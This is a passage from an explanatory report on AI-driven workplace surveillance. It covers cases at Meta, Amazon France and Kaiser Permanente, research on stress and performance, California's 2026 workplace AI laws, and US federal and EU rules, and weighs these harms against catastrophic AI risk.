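AI also lets managers review far more of what people do. Suppose a supervisor has 20 workers who each take 40 calls a day. She might listen to eight of those 800 calls, but software can transcribe and score all of them, and a language model can summarise each worker's calls, emails and messages in a paragraph. Before language models became common, office software could already use such records to work out how long people spent in meetings and which employees influenced others, according to *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022).

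When software checks everything, even a low error rate produces many false accusations. Suppose a worker takes 500 calls a month and is rude on five of them. A tool that catches 80% of rude calls and wrongly flags 5% of polite ones will flag about 29 calls, of which 25 were polite. Her manager would have to listen to all 29 to find the four rude ones. A manager who looks only at the total will see almost six times as many rude calls as she actually had.

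Some employers now record their staff to train AI. In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it was installing software on their computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta wanted the data to build AI agents that can do office tasks on their own. Fortune (2026) reported that the software runs on a list of work apps and websites and also takes some screenshots. A memo described it as a way for ordinary employees to help models with tasks the models did badly, such as using drop-down menus.

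A Meta spokesperson said that the recording was solely for AI training and had nothing to do with surveillance or performance reviews (heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*). If Meta keeps this promise, the data won't hurt anyone's performance review. But employees could not opt out, and some protested, according to *Meta's Employee Monitoring for AI Training Sparks Privacy Concerns and Staff Protests* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. They also had reason to worry about their jobs, because Reuters reported that Meta planned to lay off 10% of its staff worldwide, and the recordings could help train software to do some of the remaining employees' work.

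### Amazon's warehouses in France

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected Amazon's French operations in November 2019 and later described the company's warehouse monitoring in *Employee monitoring* (2024). Each worker carried a scanner to record tasks such as shelving or packing an item, and Amazon's system used every scan to calculate that person's quality of work, productivity and periods of inactivity. Managers used the results to move people between tasks during the day, plan shifts, choose whom to train and assess each worker every week. Amazon kept the data and the results for 31 days.

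The CNIL objected to three indicators in particular:

- "Stow machine gun" registered an error when a worker shelving goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" showed when a scanner had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" showed interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The stow machine gun indicator flagged workers for scanning too fast, which Amazon thought led to mistakes. The other two indicators could require a worker to explain a toilet break. The CNIL accepted that Amazon needed scanners and real-time data to run its warehouses, but ruled all three indicators illegal. It thought weekly totals would have been enough for appraisals. In December 2023 it fined the company €32 million.

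Two years later the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million and ruled that the three indicators were lawful. According to PPC Land, the court reasoned that the stow machine gun indicator did not require anyone to work at a particular speed, and that the idle-time indicator did not count pauses of less than ten minutes. It said the latency indicator covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks, a narrower description than the CNIL had given. But the court agreed that Amazon had no good reason to keep every indicator for 31 days, and called this serious negligence.

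Critics can therefore no longer cite the original fine as proof that Amazon timed its workers' pauses illegally. But the ruling doesn't show that the monitoring was harmless, because the court was applying data protection law, and a lawful indicator can still make people anxious. The CNIL had written that the scanners put several thousand workers under continuous pressure, but that was a regulator's judgement, and other research is needed to show how much pressure monitoring causes.

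### Nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, the largest private employer in California, runs call centres where nurses advise patients and decide how urgently they need care. In July 2026, the investigative outlet The Markup published *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care*, in which seven current and former nurses described the monitoring there. They said that managers routinely criticised nurses or called them into meetings for spending more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call times affected nurses' monthly scores. Kaiser also used software that tried to predict each day whether a nurse was being unproductive.

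In the summer of 2024 Kaiser began testing an AI tool that rated the empathy and tone of nurses and patients. Nurses organised a petition against it, and one said the tool "would grade us wrong all the time". The test ended that November, but the complaint about call times continued. Managers told union representatives that they might bring the tool back.

Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, spent more than an hour on the phone with a suicidal man while she waited for the police to reach him. She knew the call would raise her average call time. Suppose a nurse takes 100 calls in a week, of which 99 average 14.5 minutes and one lasts 75 minutes. Her average for the week rises to 15.1 minutes and passes the limit. The median, the length of the middle call when they are ranked from shortest to longest, would hardly change, so a manager who used it would not penalise a nurse for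 one emergency.

Another nurse said she had wanted to comfort an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer, but held back for fear of a lower score, a loss to the patient that measures of call length would not capture.

Kaiser says that it does not use average call time to assess performance and that people review what its tools produce. Outsiders can't check these claims because Kaiser would not describe its systems or answer questions about the empathy test. The nurses have an interest too, because at least three of those quoted were union representatives and their union was about to negotiate a contract in which AI was likely to be an issue. But theirs is not the only complaint. A call-centre nurse told KFF Health News about an unwritten limit of 12 minutes per call.

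Nobody has shown that the time pressure injured a patient. CalMatters asked a state regulator for records in 2024 and found no patient complaints about Kaiser's call times. This is only slightly reassuring, since a patient who gets bad advice on a short call may not know that the nurse was in a hurry. Sanchez said she had not seen Kaiser fire anyone for long calls, but she worried that the pressure would lead nurses to quit or retire early.

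### How common monitoring is

The best recent figures come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries, asking whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

| Share of firms using | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one tool | 90% | 79% | 40% |
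| Tools to instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Tools to monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Tools to evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

American firms also use more of these tools. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least 10 of the 15, while most Japanese firms that used any had only one type.

These rates are high partly because the OECD defines algorithmic management broadly. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) includes software without any AI, and a company that only uses a program to schedule shifts counts as a user. The monitoring category covers both software that records working hours and software that analyses the tone of emails. The survey also counts firms rather than workers, so a firm may appear in the table even if it monitors only its drivers. Employers in Europe were more likely to record hours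 and completed tasks than to collect health data, locations or the content of conversations. Across all six countries, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor work and 23% used it to reward good work.

GAO's reports describe the variety of monitoring tools but not how widely employers use them. The 2024 report summarises 217 comments that the White House received in 2023, and 51 of the people and groups who commented mentioned cameras. Because they chose to write in, their number can't be used to estimate what share of employers use cameras. The most recent representative American survey that Siegel and colleagues could find was from 2007, when about half of the companies surveyed monitored staff electronically. That survey and the OECD's asked about different things, so the OECD's figure of 90% does not mean that monitoring has nearly doubled since 2007.

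### Effects on stress and performance

Two teams have each combined dozens of earlier studies to estimate the average effects of electronic monitoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) used 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. Siegel and colleagues used 70 samples. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

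| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Feeling that privacy has been invaded | 0.34 | not measured |
| Behaviour that harms the employer | not measured | 0.09 |

If stress followed a bell curve in a group of 100 monitored workers and in a group of 100 similar unmonitored ones, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that about 58 of the monitored workers were more stressed than the typical person among all 200, compared with about 42 of the unmonitored. With a correlation of 0.11, the numbers would be about 54 and 46. So monitoring makes a noticeable difference across a large workforce, but both groups include many calm workers and many stressed ones.

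The finding on stress is the most consistent. Ravid and colleagues found that the effect hardly varied with why employers monitored workers or what they recorded. Their estimate for job satisfaction was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, while Siegel and colleagues found a small decrease. The two teams probably used many of the same studies, so their agreement about stress is weaker evidence than if they had collected separate data.

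Neither team found that monitoring clearly improves performance overall, although employers give better performance as one of their main reasons for it. The purpose of monitoring seems to matter. In Ravid and colleagues' samples, monitoring for administrative or safety reasons was associated with somewhat better performance (0.16), but monitoring for no stated reason was not (−0.07, with a margin of error that includes zero). None of the studies of monitoring for training measured stress, so this evidence cannot show whether a supportive employer avoids causing it.

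Some individual studies are more favourable to employers. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, followed 223 employees in China and found that they performed better when monitored, whether the aim was to develop their skills or to prevent misconduct. This was partly because monitored employees felt more capable. An older study of call centres, *The Invisible Eye*, found that call quality was higher when assessments were more frequent. Both results may be right for those workplaces, but they carry less weight than an average over dozens of samples. A call that scores well on an employer's quality measure also may not have helped the caller.

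The averages may also understate the harm. Many experiments took place in laboratories, and in one, students put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes. Such a study can hardly reproduce years of monitoring by an employer who can dismiss the worker. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects on stress and satisfaction, and that performance targets may worsen those effects. Most of this research also predates the software that now scores emotions. The Markup describes a 2023 survey of call centres in four developed countries that comes closer to current practice. Workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. Nearly half of those surveyed said that AI tools made their jobs more stressful.

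GAO's 2025 report draws on 122 studies and interviews with 11 organisations. Eight of the 38 studies on mental health found that constant surveillance was harmful, and six found harm when employers did not explain what they collected or why. Four studies found that monitoring raised the risk of injury. For example, delivery drivers may take chances on the road to meet a schedule that does not allow for traffic. GAO cautions that many studies relied on what workers said about themselves, and that few used clinical measures or followed people over time.

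In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study based on interviews and Reddit posts, some workers thought monitoring could be useful for training and accountability. Many others said it went beyond what their jobs required, and that the stress made them less productive. One had resigned because of it.

### What employers say in its favour

Employers say monitoring keeps people safe, protects property, makes evaluation fairer and provides records that the law may require. The evidence is strongest for safety. Ten of the 11 organisations GAO interviewed said digital tools can warn workers about dangers to their health. Sensors can detect gas or extreme heat on an oil rig, or a driver falling asleep. Some workers have asked for such tools, and one union negotiated GPS panic buttons for hotel housekeepers, who sometimes face sexual assault by guests.

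GAO also counts 13 studies that found monitoring could reduce the risk of injury, three times as many as found it raised the risk. This comparison overstates the evidence that employers' monitoring makes workers safer. A sensor that detects exhaustion protects a builder only if his manager then lets him rest, and many of the 13 studies tested whether a device could detect fatigue or unsafe movements, not whether injuries fell after a company introduced it.

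The case for monitoring workers to prevent fraud and misconduct is weaker than it sounds. Siegel and colleagues found slightly more of what they call counterproductive behaviour among monitored workers, such as wasting the company's resources or doing less work than agreed. This may be because people who feel distrusted take revenge, or because employers monitor more closely where they already have problems. Cameras can still help identify a thief when they fail to deter the theft.

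Software can in principle evaluate people more fairly than a supervisor with favourites, because it applies the same rule to everyone. A uniform rule can still be unfair if its benchmark comes from a group with few older or disabled workers. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who used these tools said their decisions had improved. American managers commonly thought the software reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Nearly two-thirds of managers who used the tools reported at least one concern, most often that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision.

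Employers sometimes need records to meet a legal duty or defend themselves in court. A log of hours can show that a company paid its staff correctly, and a police officer's body camera can show what happened during an arrest. These needs justify keeping particular records for as long as someone might need them, but they are a poor reason to rate a nurse's empathy or to keep a warehouse worker's every pause on record for a month.

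### A small harm to many people and an extreme risk

Monitoring is already widespread, and its average effect on stress is small and fairly well measured. Nobody can measure the chance that an AI system will kill millions of people, because it has never happened. This difference doesn't justify dismissing catastrophe as speculation, as some people do, or monitoring as trivial, as others do.

A small harm becomes large when enough people suffer it. If 50 million workers would each pay $200 a year to be free of the extra stress of monitoring, their total loss is $10 billion a year. A disaster that would do $500 billion of damage and has a 1% chance of happening each year costs $5 billion a year on average, so monitoring would be the bigger problem. But if the disaster would also kill 10 million people, and each life is valued at $10 million, which is close to the figure American regulators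 use, the deaths alone would be a loss of $100 trillion. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that each year would cost $100 billion a year on average. Any claim about which problem is worse therefore relies on a guess about how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be.

Monitoring also harms workers unevenly, which an average doesn't show. Most monitored workers lose a little peace of mind or privacy, but a few lose a job because software misinterpreted their accent, or are injured trying to meet an impossible target. Employers can correct such mistakes, at least for the next worker. Kaiser, for example, tried its empathy tool for a few months and stopped. An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to correct the mistakes that caused it.

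Mostly different companies monitor workers and develop AI models, which also matters to the claim that safety warnings distract from surveillance. Kaiser would have the same reasons to time its nurses' calls if no AI executive had ever mentioned extinction. Amazon and Meta both monitor staff and develop AI models, so they would gain more from a distraction, but Meta has usually dismissed talk of catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI have a less direct interest. Employers can use language models like theirs to score calls and summarise a worker's day, so strict limits on monitoring could reduce their sales.

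## Laws on workplace surveillance in the United States and Europe

In September 2025 the California legislature passed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. Its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, called it the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill covered automated decision systems, meaning software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. *SB 7 (McNerney)* (California Legislature, 2025) would also have required employers to notify every worker such a system would foreseeably affect, and to keep an updated list of the systems they used.

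Business groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to stop it. CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2025), a letter from the state chamber of commerce and its allies, complained that the bill regulated even low-risk software and covered employers of every size. Newsom vetoed it on October 13. His message, which appears in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), accepted that unregulated software could harm workers but gave three reasons for refusing to sign:

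- The bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools".
- It stopped employers from using customer ratings as the main input to a decision, which could deprive good workers of rewards.
- The state's privacy agency was about to regulate automated decisions, and Newsom wanted to see how well those rules worked first.

CalChamber (2025) thanked Newsom the same day and offered to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach". On September 30, 2026, his last day to act on bills before leaving office, Newsom signed a narrower version of SB 7 and two laws on surveillance.

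| | SB 947 | AB 1331 | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ban | Disciplining or dismissing employees solely by software | Monitoring employees in workplace bathrooms | Using AI to infer emotions or collect neural data |
| Main exceptions | Union contracts that waive the law and protect workers from algorithmic management | Court orders; badges and alarms without audio, video or built-in AI | Tools that ensure safety |
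| Penalty per violation | $500 | Up to $500 | Up to $500 |
| Enforcers | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | The same | The same |
| Starts | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

All three cover public as well as private employers, and all three exempt some aircraft and defence work under federal rules or contracts.

### Dismissal by software

Under SB 947, an employer that relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't confirm the software's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. If the employer does discipline or dismiss the employee, it must tell them in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person checked the result, and name someone to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the software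 used.

The law's weak point is what it counts as corroboration. The signed text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lets the reviewer use personnel files or interviews, but also the same data that produced the score. The law would therefore let a reviewer check only the scanner log in the case of the warehouse worker whose conveyor belt jammed. That reviewer might confirm the warning, whereas one who asked her supervisor would learn that the score was misleading.

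The text doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might claim that a manager made the decision and merely glanced at a score. The legislature anticipated this, so if the state brings a case and shows that software played a part in the decision, the employer must prove that it either did not rely primarily on the software or followed the rules. This should help, since the employer holds most of the evidence.

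SB 947 also bans software that infers an employee's religion, disability or other protected characteristics. Another clause forbids employers to use software to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". Because of the word "and", an employer might be able to predict who will join a union as long as it takes no adverse action against them.

The bill was much stronger in the spring. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which records the bill's successive versions, includes a Senate committee's account of the objections employers raised that April. The law omits most of the provisions they opposed.

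| Subject | April 2026 version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review and notice | Software "assists" with a decision | Employer relies "primarily" on software |
| Data a worker can request | A copy of the last 12 months of data | A description of the data |
| Customer ratings | Could not be the main input | No such limit; reviews can help corroborate a decision |
| Pay based on data about an individual | Restricted | No rule |
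| Independent contractors | Protected | Not protected |
| Lawsuits by workers | Allowed | Provision removed |

Some of the objections were reasonable. Under the April version, an employer would have had to investigate and send a notice even if software had contributed only 1% to a decision. Workers who receive notices about every trivial use of software may stop reading them.

Other cuts removed protection from people who probably needed it. As an example for the clause on pay, McNerney cited ShiftKey, an app nurses use to find shifts. He said it used data on how often and how quickly each nurse accepted work to offer the lowest wage she was likely to take. Nurses who work through such apps are often contractors, so the final law would not protect them from dismissal by software either.

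### Bathrooms and emotions

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored all three bills with the Teamsters, describes AB 1331 as a ban on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. The signed text, in CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026), is broader in that it covers cameras, location trackers and other monitoring devices whether or not they use AI. Employees may also leave such devices behind when they enter a bathroom, unless they are legally required to stay available during breaks.

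Even so, AB 1331 changes little, because California already banned employers from making audio or video recordings of staff in restrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms. The law mainly extends the ban to other kinds of tracking, and only in bathrooms. According to the California Legislature's *AB 1331 (Elhawary)*, the August 2025 version also covered locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, cafeterias and rooms where mothers express milk, and would have stopped employers from collecting data on how often workers used those areas. The final version lets an employer check its tools for an employee's entry to and exit from a bathroom. That appears to let employers keep timing toilet breaks, one of the practices warehouse workers most resent.

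AB 1883 shrank even more. The March 2026 version would have banned emotion recognition, most facial recognition, software that identifies people by how they walk, and the collection of neural data, meaning measurements of the brain or nervous system, from a headset for example. It would also have banned tools that identify workers engaged in legally protected activity such as organising a union. Its author, Assembly member Isaac Bryan, said that Whole Foods had mapped which of its stores were likely to unionise, and that a company called Perceptyx sold a "union vulnerability index". CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that only the bans on emotion recognition and neural data survived, and both apply only to tools that use AI. Few employers collect neural data, so that ban will do more to prevent future monitoring than to end current monitoring.

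The ban on inferring emotions affects software that call centres already use. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, says that technology for scoring empathy had trouble with her hoarse voice, and calls the new laws "a big win for us". But AB 1883 may not ban such a tool, because an employer could argue that the software rates how a nurse sounds to a patient and does not predict what she feels. The exception for safety could also be wide, since a trucking company might say that it needs to know whether its drivers are angry.

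Employers in California can still log keystrokes, record locations, count idle minutes and use the results to set targets. Barnes & Thornburg (2026), a law firm that advises employers, noted before the signing that AB 1883 "does not ban workplace surveillance across the board". Meta could continue to record its employees' mouse movements to train AI, because that doesn't require collecting neural data or inferring their moods.

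### Whether workers can sue

Earlier versions of all three bills expressly allowed workers to sue, but legislators removed that right from each bill. AB 1883 still contains the provision that "an employee, the Labor Commissioner, or a public prosecutor may recover a penalty". This may be left over from earlier drafts, but a worker's lawyer could argue that it must have some legal effect.

Workers may also be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees seek penalties under the Labor Code on the state's behalf. All three laws are in the Labor Code, and none of them rules out such a suit. Most of the money would go to the state, so a suit would punish the employer more than it would compensate the worker.

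Otherwise, enforcement depends on officials. The Labor Commissioner "may" enforce the laws, whereas earlier drafts required the commissioner to do so. In 2024 the state auditor reported that the commissioner's office had a backlog of 47,000 claims for unpaid wages, so complaints about software will compete with those claims. Public prosecutors can also bring cases, but the law that lets them do so expires on January 1, 2029. Unless the legislature renews it, they will have only 18 months to enforce SB 947.

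Whether a $500 penalty deters an employer depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company dismisses 100 people a year based on software recommendations, and a proper review of each case would cost $60 of a manager's time. Skipping the reviews saves $6,000 and risks $50,000 in penalties, so it pays only if the chance of punishment is below 12%. With such a backlog, the chance could well be lower. A court can also add punitive damages, which would make skipping reviews riskier.

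Small penalties can add up, as Barnes & Thornburg warned employers. Another California law, in force since 2022, requires warehouses to tell workers their quotas in writing and bans quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the bathroom. In 2024 the Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million under that law for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, or $100 each. At $500 each, the fine would have been $29.5 million. A company that ran emotion software on every call could commit violations as quickly, if courts count each use separately.

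### Who fought the bills

Unions led the campaign for the bills, with support from privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which backed SB 947. The opposition extended well beyond the technology industry to grocers, farmers, truckers, landlords, credit unions, and associations of cities and counties. The local governments said nobody had given them examples of public employers misusing the software, and that their staff could already appeal dismissals under union contracts.

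Uber and Lyft opposed SB 947 in their own names. They argued that it would make rides less safe. They also argued that it conflicted with a ballot measure that defines their drivers as contractors and with a 2025 law that lets drivers bargain over deactivation, the platforms' equivalent of dismissal. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, which gave the two companies most of what they wanted.

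Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are not among the registered supporters or opponents in the committee reports on SB 947 and AB 1883. Two technology trade groups, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 947, and TechNet also opposed AB 1883. An AI company can let its trade association take an unpopular position for it, so its absence from the list does not prove that it was neutral. But nothing in the record suggests that anyone used warnings of AI catastrophe to argue against these bills. Opponents wrote about costs, lawsuits, fraud detection and confidential files.

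Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, said the laws passed despite "millions of dollars spent to defeat them". This figure can't be confirmed from California's lobbying reports, because companies and associations must disclose their total spending each quarter and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, for instance, lobbies on hundreds of bills a year.

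The changes to SB 947 match the employers' objections closely enough to suggest that lobbying worked. However, legislative staff had raised some of the same doubts, including whether the bill should cover contractors and whether the clause on pay was clear, so employers may simply have pointed out real flaws. Their influence amounts to capture only where it harmed the public, and the loss of protection for contractors is more likely to have done so than the loss of notices about trivial software.

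### Why Newsom changed his mind

Newsom could fairly say that the bill he signed, SB 947, was different from the one he vetoed, SB 7. Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, wrote that McNerney had revised SB 7 to address the veto message. SB 947 dropped the requirement to notify workers before using software, and its final version also dropped the limit on customer ratings.

Newsom's third objection still applied when he signed SB 947, though. He had said the state should assess how well the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions worked before passing another law. The agency completed its regulations in September 2025, but companies did not have to comply with those rules until January 2027, so nobody could have made that assessment by the time he signed.

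Politics helps explain why Newsom stopped waiting. In February 2026, union leaders from several states told him that his record on AI would affect their support if he ran for president in 2028. Lorena Gonzalez, head of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said members would not have "a lot of motivation to walk precincts" for a politician who ignored threats to their jobs, Local News Matters reported. Newsom issued an executive order on AI and labour policy in May (Berg, 2026, *Newsom Order Eyes Labor Protections Amid AI Growth*). In September, Shuler wrote to him in support of nine AI bills, which she called "a floor".

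Johnson reported that Newsom signed seven of the nine bills and vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. That count somewhat overstates the unions' success, because it treats a signed bill as a victory however much had been cut from it. Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), an earlier version of Johnson's article, lists the provisions cut from SB 947, including a process for appealing the software's decisions. Gonzalez told Johnson, "It should be a stronger bill". The AFL-CIO said it was too early to discuss an endorsement.

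Alarm about AI catastrophe may also have helped the bills become law. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that on the day he signed them, Newsom criticised President Trump for failing to pass federal rules while industry leaders were warning about the technology's dangers. He was using those warnings to justify state action on AI in general. The warnings cannot explain why the legislature passed SB 947 and AB 1883, since both cleared their final votes in August, before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But three weeks of headlines about extinction did not stop Newsom from signing laws about workplace bathrooms and dismissals, and may have made vetoing them more awkward.

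### Notice laws in other states

Most American employers can monitor their staff with few restrictions, and the states that regulate monitoring mostly require employers only to disclose it. Connecticut has required written notice of electronic monitoring since 1998. Delaware later passed a law requiring employers who monitor phone calls, email or internet use to give either a daily electronic notice or a single notice that the worker acknowledges. New York's law, in force since 2022, requires employers to notify new staff in writing, get their acknowledgement and display the notice where workers can see it. Fines there start at $500 and reach $3,000 for a third offence.

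Maine's newer law goes somewhat further. It covers job applicants, and it lets employees refuse to install monitoring apps on their own phones.

A notice may help someone choosing between two jobs, or someone who didn't know her employer could read her messages. It does much less for a worker who has to sign it on her first day to get paid. None of these notice laws limits how fast an employer can require people to work or gives workers a way to correct a wrong score.

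Legislators in Massachusetts and New York have proposed broader limits on monitoring and automated decisions. When California's laws passed, Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, called California the first state to pass "meaningful legislation on AI in the workplace" and said it was time for her state to act.

### Federal bills and withdrawn guidance

Congress has not passed a law on modern workplace monitoring. The main federal statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, generally lets employers monitor communications on their systems if they have a business reason or the worker's consent. In 2023 Democratic senators introduced two bills, the Stop Spying Bosses Act and the No Robot Bosses Act, but neither got out of committee. The first would have required employers to disclose their monitoring and banned them from using it to track union activity. The second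 resembled SB 7.

Federal agencies tried to apply older laws instead. In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, proposed that the board treat monitoring as presumptively illegal if it would discourage a reasonable employee from organising. An employer could defend itself by showing a business need that outweighed the harm. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that companies selling scores about workers might have to follow the law on credit reports. Employers would then need a worker's permission to get such a score, and the worker could dispute mistakes in it.

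In February 2025 the labour board's new acting general counsel, William Cowen, rescinded Abruzzo's memo, and in May the consumer bureau withdrew its advice along with dozens of other documents. These withdrawals mattered less than they may seem to, because the board had never adopted Abruzzo's proposal and the bureau's advice only interpreted an existing law. The change of administration explains them well enough. The new officials wanted less regulation of business generally, and they were no keener on rules about catastrophic risk.

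### Europe's rules

The European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions at work since February 2, 2025, almost two years before California's ban begins. The EU ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not cover software that infers their mood from written messages.

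California's law has no such limit, so on paper it bans more. But the European penalties are far larger, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with $1 billion in turnover could be fined up to $70 million, and it would have to commit 140,000 violations in California to owe as much.

The AI Act also classifies many employment systems as high-risk, including AI that evaluates workers, assigns tasks according to their behaviour or helps to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Developers will have to test and document these systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to assign trained staff to supervise them and tell workers and their representatives before using them. The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, European workers have the ban on emotion recognition but not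 these wider protections against unfair scoring.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires employers to have a legal basis for monitoring, explain it to workers, and collect only the data its purpose requires. Consent is rarely enough, because an employee can't easily refuse her boss. In December 2024 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined a property company €40,000 for software that counted any gap of three to fifteen minutes without typing or mouse movement as inactivity. The company also took regular screenshots and filmed its staff continuously. But courts can accept a good deal of close monitoring where the employer has an operational reason for it, as the reduction of Amazon's fine in France shows.

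The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and it lets individuals sue. Drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud sued in the Netherlands. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this human involvement was little more than symbolic and ruled for the drivers on that point. California may face the same dispute over SB 947 if an employer cites the approval of a reviewer who accepted every dismissal the software suggested.

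The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, is due to give stronger rights to people who work through apps. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data while they are off duty, or use data to predict whether they will join a union. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account. The worker can demand a written explanation and request a review, and the platform must normally answer that request within two weeks. These rules cover self-employed people as well as employees, so a self-employed courier in the EU would gain protection that California's legislators removed from SB 947.

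A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had until December 2, 2026 to pass. A courier's practical protection therefore depends on which laws her country has passed and how well it enforces them.

Most European workers do not work for platforms, and in December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar rules for all workers. It wanted employers to tell workers about algorithmic management, consult them on it, and leave decisions about hiring, dismissal and pay to people. It also wanted to ban the processing of data about workers' emotions, brain activity and private conversations. Only the Commission can propose such a law, and it had started asking unions and employers that month about a possible Quality Jobs Act that could cover the subject. BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, argued that the GDPR and the AI Act were already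 enough. Newsom had given a similar reason for vetoing SB 7 two months earlier. The delay to the AI Act's duties for employment systems weakens the argument in Europe.

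## How the two issues compare in attention, money and laws

Three weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, Khan and Bernhardt wrote that job losses and invasive surveillance dominated public discussion of AI, while policymakers more often focused on consumer privacy and the existential risks of frontier models. They thought this was starting to change. Their claim resembles the distraction hypothesis, except that they say privacy also draws policymakers' attention. If they are right, workplace surveillance should rank high on measures of public concern and low on measures of legislative action.

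### Attention and money

The evidence on public attention is patchy. The study of news from 27 countries found existential risk in about 7% of AI articles, but articles about worker monitoring would fall within its broader categories, so it can't show which issue got more coverage. In the October 2025 survey of campaign messages, jobs ranked first and existential risk last. The survey had no surveillance theme, and the jobs result doesn't measure concern about being monitored because it reflects fear of losing work to software.

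Campaigners have commissioned or cited polls that support both causes. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely American voters. More than eight in ten wanted human oversight of AI and accountability for companies that cause harm. Respondents chose between opposing statements, a method that can produce large majorities if one statement is unattractive. "Human oversight" also covers both issues, since voters may have in mind an engineer who can shut down a frontier model or a manager who has to read a worker's file before dismissing them.

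The same ambiguity affects the polling cited in the Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*, an April 2026 letter. In that polling, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep existing rules on AI security, and about six in ten in each party wanted new ones. Either camp can cite those majorities, but the polling doesn't show which problem voters would tackle first.

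Research money is even harder to compare. The foundation grants that Grunewald examined grew after the extinction statement, but they went to groups that study many present harms, so they are a poor guide to spending on workplace monitoring. A fair total would require sorting grants by hand, since a funder may list a study of warehouse injuries under public health. It would also have to include company spending. AI developers pay for research on dangerous models because they build such models, but an employer has little reason to fund a study of whether its monitoring makes people ill.

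### Bills, laws and fines

The UC Berkeley Labor Center keeps a guide to more than 350 bills and laws on workplace technology. Because the guide includes laws and covers anything that unions introduced or that directly affects workers, its total is not a count of 2025 bills. *The Current Landscape of Tech and Work Policy in the US*, by the Center's Khan and Bernhardt (2025), puts the number of bills affecting workers in the 2025 session alone at several hundred.

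Most bills do not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025. Of these, 131 became law, or about one in nine. None of the broad bills on electronic monitoring and algorithmic management that Khan and Bernhardt describe became law that year.

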